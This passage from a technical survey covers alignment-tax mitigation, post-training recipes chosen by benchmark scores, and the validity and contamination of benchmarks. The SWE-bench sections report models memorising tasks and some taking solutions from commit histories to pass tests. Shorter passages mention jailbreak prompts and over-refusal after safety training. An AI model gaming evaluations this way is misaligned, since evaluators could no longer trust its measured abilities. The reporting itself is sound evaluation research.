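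They suggest two reasons for the failures. Successful merges in other research often combined eight or more models, and the models in their own pairs may have drifted further apart. The number of models can't explain the disagreement with Lin and colleagues, who also merged only two. The distance between models is a more plausible explanation, since Lin's team undid part of a single round of preference training, while OpenThinker3 had been heavily trained on long reasoning.

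Answer length may also matter. Lin's models wrote at most 196 tokens per answer, while Harmon's could write over 32,000. If a merged model had a 0.01% chance at each token of falling into a loop it couldn't leave, it would get stuck in about 2% of 196-token answers but 63% of 10,000-token ones. A fault that could ruin a reasoning model might therefore barely show up in tests with short answers.

Harmon's item-by-item counting can't be the main explanation, because in the worst case the average collapsed too.

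After ordinary safety training, averaging the new model's weights with the original's seems to produce a model that scores between the two. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on refusals of harmful requests. Training lowered its score on instruction following (IFEval) from 64.33 to 57.30 and raised its score for resisting jailbreaks from 44.83 to 90.48. Averaging with the original brought the instruction-following score back up to 61.74, but lowered the jailbreak score to 66.65.

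### Choosing preference data that does less damage

Two methods from 2026 go further and write the tax down as a quantity to minimise. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define it as the drop in a model's mean score on five benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K (school mathematics). They look for the subset of preference data that maximises

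alignment gain − drop in mean benchmark score

The alignment gain is the rise in preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs where the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. One point of preference accuracy therefore counts as much as one point on the five tests, and the paper gives no argument for weighting them equally.

Trying every subset is impossible, so their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score and keeps the 5% with the lowest. The score combines three features:

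- The reference margin is the gap between the average log-probabilities per token that the starting model gives the two answers. If the model already strongly favours one of them, training either teaches it little or has to overturn a firm habit.
- A large difference in length inflates the update that DPO makes, whatever the quality of the answers.
- Word overlap with general benchmark data is a rough sign that the pair will compete with abilities the developer wants to keep.

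To test these features, the team sorted Anthropic's comparisons into fifths by each feature in turn and trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on each fifth. When they sorted by margin, benchmark performance fell by 0.08 points after training on the safest fifth and by 3.48 after training on the riskiest. When they sorted by length difference, the drops were 0.38 and 2.19 points. Word overlap didn't predict forgetting, but high overlap went with a smaller alignment gain (1.67 points, compared with 3.80 for low overlap).

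The table compares training on all the data, on a random 5%, and on the 5% that BALIGN selects. Each cell gives the benchmark drop, then the alignment gain, in points.

| Model and data | All data | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
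| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Much of the tax disappears when the developer trains on less data. For Llama, training on a random 5% of the data achieves nearly three quarters of BALIGN's reduction on helpfulness and almost all of it on harmlessness. Selection mostly adds alignment gain, since random samples produce less gain than the full data and BALIGN's samples produce slightly more. That is still useful, but it would be more convincing if people had rated the models' answers, because preference accuracy is measured without the model writing any.

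Some of BALIGN's leads over rival selection methods are also very small. For Llama on helpfulness, BALIGN lost 0.86 points on the five-test mean and the runner-up lost 1.07. HumanEval has 164 problems, so solving two more of them would raise the mean by more than that difference.

### Removing the conflicting part of each update

The method from Sun and colleagues leaves the data alone and changes the updates. They start from the gradient of the safety loss, g, which training follows downhill. They also compute gradients on a small reference set of ordinary tasks and turn these into perpendicular directions of length 1, called u₁, u₂ and so on. Before each update, they remove the part of g that lies along those directions:

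g_new = g − Σ (g · u_j) u_j

A model with two parameters might have a safety gradient of (2, −4) and a single reference gradient of (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 1.2 − 3.2 = −2. Because it is negative, a small gradient descent step on the safety loss also raises the reference loss. With a step size of 0.01, the safety loss would fall by about 0.20 and the reference loss would rise by about 0.02. Projection changes the gradient to (3.2, −2.4). The safety loss now falls by about 0.16, a fifth less than before, and the reference loss stays the same for that one small step.

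This holds only for small steps and only for the reference losses, and Sun and colleagues state that it guarantees nothing about abilities in general. The directions also become outdated as the model changes, so the team recomputed them every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 in DPO. The reference set contained only 200 examples of helpful answers from UltraFeedback and 200 of truthful ones from HaluEval. Supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay of 10,000 general examples.

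The main result is an "average gain" over ten tests, four of safety and six of other qualities. After supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the gain rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama 3.1 8B. But it is an average of percentage changes from the starting model, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, does exactly that. Qwen answered 3.33% of them correctly before safety training, 0.53% after the ordinary version and 3.03% after the version with projection. The 2.5-point difference between the two versions accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of extra average gain. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement, and the other nine tests together lower it slightly, mainly because the model refused fewer toxic requests. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the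 separate scores, and those for instruction following are better evidence than the average. Llama's IFEval score fell from 67.28 to 43.25 with ordinary training and to 57.67 with projection.

### Evidence from outside the tests

All these methods do well on the tests their developers monitored. A method could do that by preserving the model's abilities broadly, or by preserving its performance on those tests and little else.

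Lin and colleagues show that narrow protection is a real danger. They tested AdaMerging, an earlier method that uses examples of a task to set a separate mixing ratio for every layer. When they gave it reading questions, the merged model did poorly on common sense. HMA is less exposed to this problem because it has only three ratios and sets them without using any benchmark questions. Its results on reading, common sense and translation are therefore fairly good evidence of general protection, although the team picked the recommended α after looking at the same tests, and none of the tests covers mathematics or code.

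BALIGN has the weakest evidence here. Kim and colleagues tuned its settings on held-back questions from the five benchmarks they report results on, and the word-overlap feature uses text from the same sources. Filtering out lopsided pairs may well protect other abilities too, but they report no test outside those five benchmarks.

Sun and colleagues also tested projection on mathematics, which neither of their reference sets was chosen to cover. It beat ordinary training in five of six comparisons across three tests, with margins of at most 1.2 points. Their table leaves out the starting model, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training lowered the mathematics scores at all.

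The most interesting check replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen's SimpleQA score was 3.44%, compared with 0.79% without projection, and IFEval rose from 57.30 to 60.63. The mathematics problems had protected factual recall, which is hard to explain if each reference set protects only the ability it was chosen to represent.

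The model may have lost little knowledge and instead learned from the safety data, which consisted of refusals, to decline questions it could have answered. Training on examples with one definite answer may have countered that habit. HaluEval's short answers also restored the SimpleQA score, while UltraFeedback's more open-ended answers, used alone, raised it only to 1.16%. SimpleQA grades wrong and declined answers separately, so publishing both counts would show whether the model had forgotten the facts or was declining to give them.

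## Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3: choosing a recipe by a suite of benchmarks

A mixing ratio or a data filter is one decision. A full post-training recipe contains dozens, including which datasets to use, how much of each, which learning rate and which checkpoint to keep. Few developers publish how they make these choices. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, give the scores behind most of theirs. (The first author also wrote the post-training textbook cited in earlier sections.)

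### The development suite

The Tülu 3 team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and listed the skills it wanted to improve. For nearly every skill, it chose some public benchmarks to use while building the models (the development suite) and others to use only after the models were finished.

| Skill | Development tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
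| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instructions and chat | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

The overall score is the unweighted mean of the twelve development scores, so a one-point gain in safety raises it as much as a one-point gain in trivia.

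The scores also influenced how the team removed leaked test questions from the training data. The team dropped any dataset that overlapped with a held-out test. If a dataset overlapped with a development test, the team dropped it only when the model scored about as well without it, and otherwise deleted just the matching examples. One mathematics dataset lost 11.3% of its examples this way.

### Building the data mix

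The team first trained specialised models, judging each only on its own skill, to find out how well a model could do at that skill. It then combined the data used to train them and kept adding, removing and shrinking datasets to make one general model perform nearly as well as the specialised ones.

Afterwards, the team removed one source at a time and retrained the 8B model.

| Source removed | Mean of twelve scores | Largest fall |
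|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2, 12.4 → 7.5 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | Safety, 93.1 → 74.7 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | IFEval, 72.8 → 53.6 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | GSM8K, 76.2 → 64.1 |

The persona data consists of mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoints of many invented people, which keeps the prompts varied.

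Each data source mainly affected one or two tests. Removing the safety data changed the other eleven scores by less than two points, and most of them fell, so the safety data caused almost no alignment tax at this stage.

Small differences in scores are easier to misread. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K, among other scores, fell without the persona data, but their figures show that it rose from 76.2 to 76.8.

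### Preference data and checkpoints

For the next stage, DPO, the team made persona preference pairs for mathematics, coding and instruction following. The instruction-following pairs raised both the IFEval score and the overall mean. The mathematics and coding pairs didn't improve scores on the tests they were meant for and slightly lowered the mean, so the team dropped them.

The team published results for fourteen preference mixes, with mean scores from 60.54 to 62.27. The final 8B recipe appears to use the second-best mix, which scored 61.99. That mix differs from the best one only in including the persona pairs for instruction following, and the team accepted a slightly lower mean for a better IFEval score.

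The last stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check. The team tested the 8B model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval. Some runs scored higher than the released model on GSM8K (89.4% compared with 87.6%) and IFEval (84.8% compared with 82.4%). The rest of the suite served as a guardrail against choosing these runs, which tended to do worse on other tests and had a lower mean.

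The mean can also rise despite a large fall in one score. The 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, while the mean of all twelve scores rose from 60.6 to 65.1. Much of the fall came from weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On one set of these, Do-Anything-Now, the model's score fell from 88.3 to 62.0. Its score on XSTest, which also penalises refusals of harmless requests, rose from 90.4 to 93.3, so some of the lost caution was probably excessive. But a developer who cared about jailbreaks would have needed a separate limit on the jailbreak score.

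### How many accepted changes are luck

A ranking of fourteen mixes that score within two points of each other may not be reliable. The noise Lambert reports for single tests is about as large as many of the gains that developers act on.

Suppose a team uses a 500-question test and changes its training recipe in a way that has no real effect. The retrained model will still answer some questions differently. If 25 answers flip, and each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of √25 = 5 questions, or one percentage point.

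The team accepts any change that raises the score by at least a point. A change with no effect passes if at least 15 of its 25 flips are gains, which happens 21% of the time. Suppose the team tries 50 changes, of which 40 have no effect and 10 really add one point. Each flip from a useful change has a 60% chance of being a gain, so useful changes pass 59% of the time. The table gives the expected number of changes that pass, and how that number changes with more questions.

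| Rule | Useless changes accepted (of 40) | Useful changes accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One-point gain on 500 questions | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| The same, then again on 500 fresh questions | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| One-point gain on 2,000 questions | 1.1 | 5.4 |

Under the simplest rule, more than half of the accepted changes pass by luck, and these appear to add 1.4 points each on average. A second test removes most of them but also rejects many useful changes. If the developer can get a test four times as large, it removes more of the lucky changes and rejects fewer of the useful ones.

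A mean over many tests varies less than a single score. If twelve tests each have an independent error of one point, their mean has an error of about 0.3. When Lambert and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning of the 8B model with five random seeds, the means ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. Removing any of the four data sources lowered the mean by at least 1.2 points, so those drops are very unlikely to be due to chance.

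The results for the preference mixes are less certain. Two of the fourteen entries seem to list the same datasets, yet they score 62.27 and 61.25. The entries may differ in a way the table doesn't show. If they don't, repeating a run can change the mean by a point, so the order of most of the mixes means little.

The 70B model also varied more between seeds, with means of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 after supervised fine-tuning. The team kept the best run, which is sensible because that model may really be better than the other two. But anyone who repeats the recipe should expect a score closer to 71.5, the average of the three runs.

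### What carried over to the held-out tests

Held-out tests can expose choices that scored well by luck, and real improvements that are too narrow to be of much use. Tülu 3 has an example of each.

Including the mathematics data in supervised fine-tuning raised the 8B model's score on MATH from 23.5 to 31.5 and on the held-out DeepMind Mathematics benchmark from 23.3 to 32.3.

The persona data raised IFEval by 19.2 points, far too large a gain to be chance. IFEval checks 25 kinds of constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the team had generated its persona prompts from the same 25 kinds. The team wrote 52 new constraints for the held-out IFEval-OOD, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. On these, the model scored 18.0 without the persona data and 17.6 with it. The model had apparently learned IFEval's constraints but little about following constraints in general.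 DPO raised both scores, IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1 and IFEval-OOD from 17.6 to 23.9.

DPO raised the 70B model's MATH score from 53.7 to 62.3 but did not improve its DeepMind Mathematics score, which went from 49.7 to 49.4. Lambert and colleagues mainly blame formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models had started using LaTeX on DeepMind's questions too, which disrupted their reasoning and caused errors in answer extraction.

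The finished Tülu 3 70B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct come from the same base model. Tülu 3 scored higher on the development suite (76.2 to 74.1) but lower on the held-out suite (47.2 to 51.3). The held-out results may favor Meta's model, because Meta could have used some of those tests during development and one of them, HREF, uses that model as its judge. Even so, one would expect a reversal like this when a team has tuned its choices to one set of tests.

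### Olmo 3: reducing the noise first

A year later, the same institute put much more work into the tests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of 43 tasks for developing the base model, more than four times as many as for its predecessor. Most of the decisions made with this suite concern pretraining data, but choosing a recipe by benchmarks poses the same problem in post-training.

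The team gathered 23,000 scores from 70 outside models and grouped tests that ranked those models similarly. After some adjustments by hand, they had six groups, including mathematics, code and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They could then judge a change in the code data by the average score on the code tests instead of by whichever single score changed.

It also measured each test's noise by scoring the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier training run, which should differ very little in ability. It dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. CruxEval, which asks what a piece of code will output, measured something useful but was noisy enough to disturb the code average, so the team reported it separately. It also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with the full test when one was available.

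Small models bring a different difficulty, because they get nearly every hard question wrong, whatever their training data. For these, the team used bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

If a small model gives the seven-byte answer "gravity" a probability of 1/128, it scores 7 bits over 7 bytes, or 1.0 bits per byte. If better data raises the probability to 1/16, the score falls to 4/7, or about 0.57. Accuracy could be zero both times, but the lower score shows that the data helped.

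To choose the proportions of the pretraining data, the team trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixes. For each benchmark task, it fitted a formula that predicted bits per byte from the mix. It then searched for the mix with the best predicted average, while limiting how often any source could repeat. In the final mix, which also reflects quality filtering, repetition increased a collection of mathematical web pages from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion, while general web text shrank from 8.1 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion.

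Post-training still involved choosing among runs. For the 32B model's supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, then spent about 12 hours on evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. After the first release, it continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

Ettinger and colleagues held out four tests for the base model, which they did not run before release. Compared with OLMo 2 32B, the new 32B base model gained 8.0 points on the development mathematics tests and 7.6 on the held-out one, DeepMind Mathematics. In coding, it gained 19.2 points on the development tests and 13.6 on the held-out one, LBPP. This is good evidence that the improvements were general, although a single held-out test per skill can give an odd result. Olmo 3 7B scored 54.7 on the development mathematics tests and 23.7 on DeepMind Mathematics,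 while Gaperon 8B, another open model, scored 16.9 and 34.1. Gaperon's higher score on the held-out test probably does not mean that it is better at mathematics.

Tests held out for one model or stage are also sometimes used to develop a later one. GPQA and AGIEval English were held out for Tülu 3, but both are in Olmo 3's post-training suite. That suite also includes BigBenchHard, one of the four tests held out from the base model's development, so BigBenchHard can no longer serve as a fresh check on the finished assistant.

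### Qwen3: accepting a lower score

Alibaba's Qwen team knowingly let some benchmark scores fall. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of post-training for the team's largest models. The first two taught the model to reason at length, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third, called thinking mode fusion, used supervised fine-tuning to add a mode that answers immediately, so that users could turn reasoning on or off. The fourth used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

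The second stage was meant to improve the model's skill at hard mathematics and coding, which then had to be preserved through the last two stages. The table gives scores for Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on.

| Test | After reasoning training | After mode fusion | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
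| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| ToolUse (the team's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The team had tried to prevent the loss. For the third stage, it had the second-stage model write new reasoning for the first-stage problems and kept only answers that passed its checks. This is a form of replay, but Chen and colleagues found that answers written in advance don't reliably prevent forgetting.

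The total fall of 2.4 points on AIME could be partly noise, since it amounts to less than one of the test's 30 questions. But the team sampled 64 answers to each question, so chance variation in the answers gives the difference between two scores a standard error of at most 1.2 points, and the total fall is at least about twice that. The half-point fall in the last stage could easily be chance. The LiveCodeBench score also fell at both stages, which makes a real loss more likely. Still, these results come from one training run, and another 30 problems might give a different figure.

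Yang and colleagues suggest that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve hard problems. They say they accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. The trade seems reasonable for most users, since the model gained 12 points on IFEval and 22 on tool use, but the second-stage model would have been slightly better for someone who wanted only competition mathematics.

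A developer can avoid this trade-off by releasing separate models for the two modes, as the Qwen team later did. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the newer thinking version of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 85.0 on AIME 2025, against 70.9 for the original in thinking mode. On LiveCodeBench v6 the scores were 66.0 and 57.4. These gains are several times larger than Qwen3-32B's losses, so most of the improvement probably came from other changes in training, and we can't tell from these figures how much combining the two modes had lowered scores.

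## Whether benchmark scores reflect how models are used

Choosing a post-training recipe by benchmark scores, as the Tülu 3 team did, makes sense only if the scores predict how well a model will do on tasks outside the tests. The best evidence that they do comes from comparing many models.

### One factor behind many tests

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) measured how strong this tendency is, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The method was exploratory factor analysis, which psychologists use to find out whether a few hidden quantities can account for people's scores on many tests. With a single factor, the equation is:

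score of model m on test b = λ_b × g_m + remainder

Scores on each test are first rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The general ability of model m is g_m, and the loading, λ_b, measures how strongly that ability is linked to test b. The remainder covers noise and anything specific to the test.

One factor was enough to summarize the test scores, and it explained 75% of their variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variance in each test (the square of the loading). Two tests with a typical loading of 0.87 should have a correlation of about 0.76, which means a score on one would account for 57% of the variation in the other. A single test is therefore very informative, but a model could still be good at one thing and poor at another.

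*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found much the same pattern in 77 base models from 21 families, with one principal component explaining nearly 80% of the variation. Principal component analysis doesn't separate shared variance from noise, so that figure is probably a little too high. But the models had no post-training, so the pattern can't come from laboratories tuning their assistants for the same tests.

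The number of factors depends on which tests and models are analysed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text fell mostly under the language modelling factor, so a developer who watched only the loss on pretraining text might miss a change in reasoning.

A strong common factor also makes it harder to show that a test measures a particular ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two requirements from measurement theory. Tests of mathematics should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If all the tests correlate with one another, a mathematics score may mostly measure how good the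 model is overall.

A bigger problem for guardrails is that these studies compare different models, which vary enormously in size and training, whereas post-training changes one model. Scores that correlate across models don't necessarily move together when one model is trained further. Post-training often moves only one or two scores, as in the Tülu 3 data experiments, so the common factor is little help in predicting where targeted training will do harm. It is more useful for detecting general damage, such as when too high a learning rate makes the model worse at nearly everything.

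### What a fall on an old test can reveal

General damage should lower scores on old, easy tests too. A simple model from educational testing gives an idea of how much. It makes the chance of a right answer depend on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose bad training lowers a model's ability by 0.5 on this scale, and the developer has three tests of 1,000 questions each.

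| Test | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Fall (points) | Standard error of one score | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50.0 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 1.58 | 7.7 |
| Easy | 94.0 | 90.5 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| Very easy | 99.3 | 98.9 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.7 |

The easy test is nearly useless for comparing two leading models, since both will score in the nineties. It still clearly detects the damage here, partly because scores near the top vary less by chance. Only the very easy test fails to detect it.

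The example assumes that the damage affects easy and hard questions alike. If training harmed only the model's ability to carry out long chains of reasoning, the score on easy questions might not change. So a steady score on an old test is only weak evidence that training did no damage, though a drop is still a good reason to investigate.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is how well a test score supports a claim about the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark designers deal with it. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

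| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways.

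These percentages are rough. Two experts read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, so it doesn't measure the quality of the dozen tests in a typical post-training suite.

Bean and colleagues examined one well-known test, GSM8K, in detail. They call it generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly valid for the much broader claim that it measures "logical reasoning". They also think contamination (the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data) has raised its scores, because models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind.

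Another example is AIME, the mathematics competition on which Qwen3 lost two points. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that people can work with on paper. A high score doesn't predict how well a model will calculate with larger numbers, which might matter more to an accountant than competition problems.

### What people ask for

Even a valid benchmark may test something that few people use models for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. The sample contained about 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. Three topics made up nearly 80% of conversations. In June 2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal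 About ChatGPT Use*, 29% of messages were requests for practical guidance, 24% for information and 24% for help with writing. Programming made up 4.2%.

In the development suite for Tülu 3, coding and mathematics each have two of the twelve scores, so each makes up 17% of the mean. AlpacaEval 2 is the only benchmark in the suite that uses a judge to rate open-ended replies, and so the only one that can represent practical guidance and writing. Those two uses together account for more than half of ChatGPT messages, but AlpacaEval 2 makes up only 8% of the mean.

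The preference for exact matching probably explains much of this. A sum has one right answer, and an email to a landlord doesn't.

The comparison exaggerates the mismatch in some ways. The ChatGPT study covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, as ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* points out, so it leaves out companies that use the models through an API, where programming may be far more common. Message counts also don't measure importance. One message can start a coding agent on a task that takes hours, and a rare use can still deserve protection, such as answering questions about a supplied text, which few InstructGPT prompts asked for.

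Still, a developer of a general assistant can't assume that the quality of its advice has held steady because its mathematics and coding scores have. FlowingData's *What people use ChatGPT for* (2025) reports another classification from the study, in which 49% of messages were "asking", 40% were "doing" and 11% were "expressing", such as personal reflection or play. No test in the Tülu 3 suite was built for "expressing" messages.

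### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Some programming benchmarks use real work, but they can also become less useful over time. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved each one. The model receives the report or request and the old code, and has to write its own code change without seeing the tests that will check it. It passes if tests that used to fail now succeed and tests that used to succeed still do.

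Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. One required the code to give a warning in exact words that did not appear in the issue report. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers checked 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one. OpenAI excluded 68.3% of these tasks based on the developers' labels and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI warned even then that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

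SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in model announcements. The best score reached 74.9% about a year later but rose only to 80.9% in the six months after that. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision with an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

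- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation, such as a function name the report never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the report didn't ask for.
- 5.1% had other problems.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could honestly solve only about 13 more tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page.

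GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software, a detail that apparently came from the release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test whether they had memorized the tasks. Each reproduced the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much of each model's score came from memorization.

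OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks. If they were right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least 105 of them. Some of these passes may have been incomplete fixes, because some broken tasks had tests too weak to catch them. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

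### Would a maintainer merge it?

A code change must satisfy a project's maintainers as well as pass its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided acceptance rates by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even with this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests.

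Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. GPT-5 passed the automated tests on 61 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Training could therefore make a model's code much sloppier without changing its SWE-bench score.

The study used models from 2024 and 2025 and gave them no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

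FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to score code changes as a project's maintainer would judge them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including style and readability. The grading combines ordinary tests with judgements by a language model. It also runs the evaluated model's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail.

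In one task, the model has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocker because any later change to the function would have affected only the first line of that warning.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, uses larger tasks and more blockers. It also checks whether a model does what a careful programmer would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1.

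Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed problems in SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI rates version 1.1 "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Cognition also sells coding models, so it has an interest in how they rank.

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, shows how differently a test can work in its two roles. Cognition made SWE-2 by post-training an existing model, Kimi K3 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). The table compares SWE-2 with Kimi K3 and a leading rival. Terminal-Bench tests models on computer tasks.

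| Test | Kimi K3 (%) | SWE-2 (%) | SWE-2's gain over Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 89.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 5.8 | 57.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 5.8 | 53.3 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 42.8 |

SWE-2 beats GPT-6 Astra by three points on the older Terminal-Bench but loses by thirty on the newer one. Yet post-training raised SWE-2's scores by similar amounts on all four tests. This evidence comes from a single model and shows a gain, whereas guardrails are meant to catch losses. But it suggests that a test can become misleading for ranking rival models and still work for comparing a model with an earlier version of itself.

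### Which failures matter for a guardrail

People often call a benchmark "broken" without saying what is wrong with it. It may measure the wrong thing, be saturated or leaked, or be a good test of something few users do. A guardrail compares two versions of one model, which makes some of these problems less serious and others worse.

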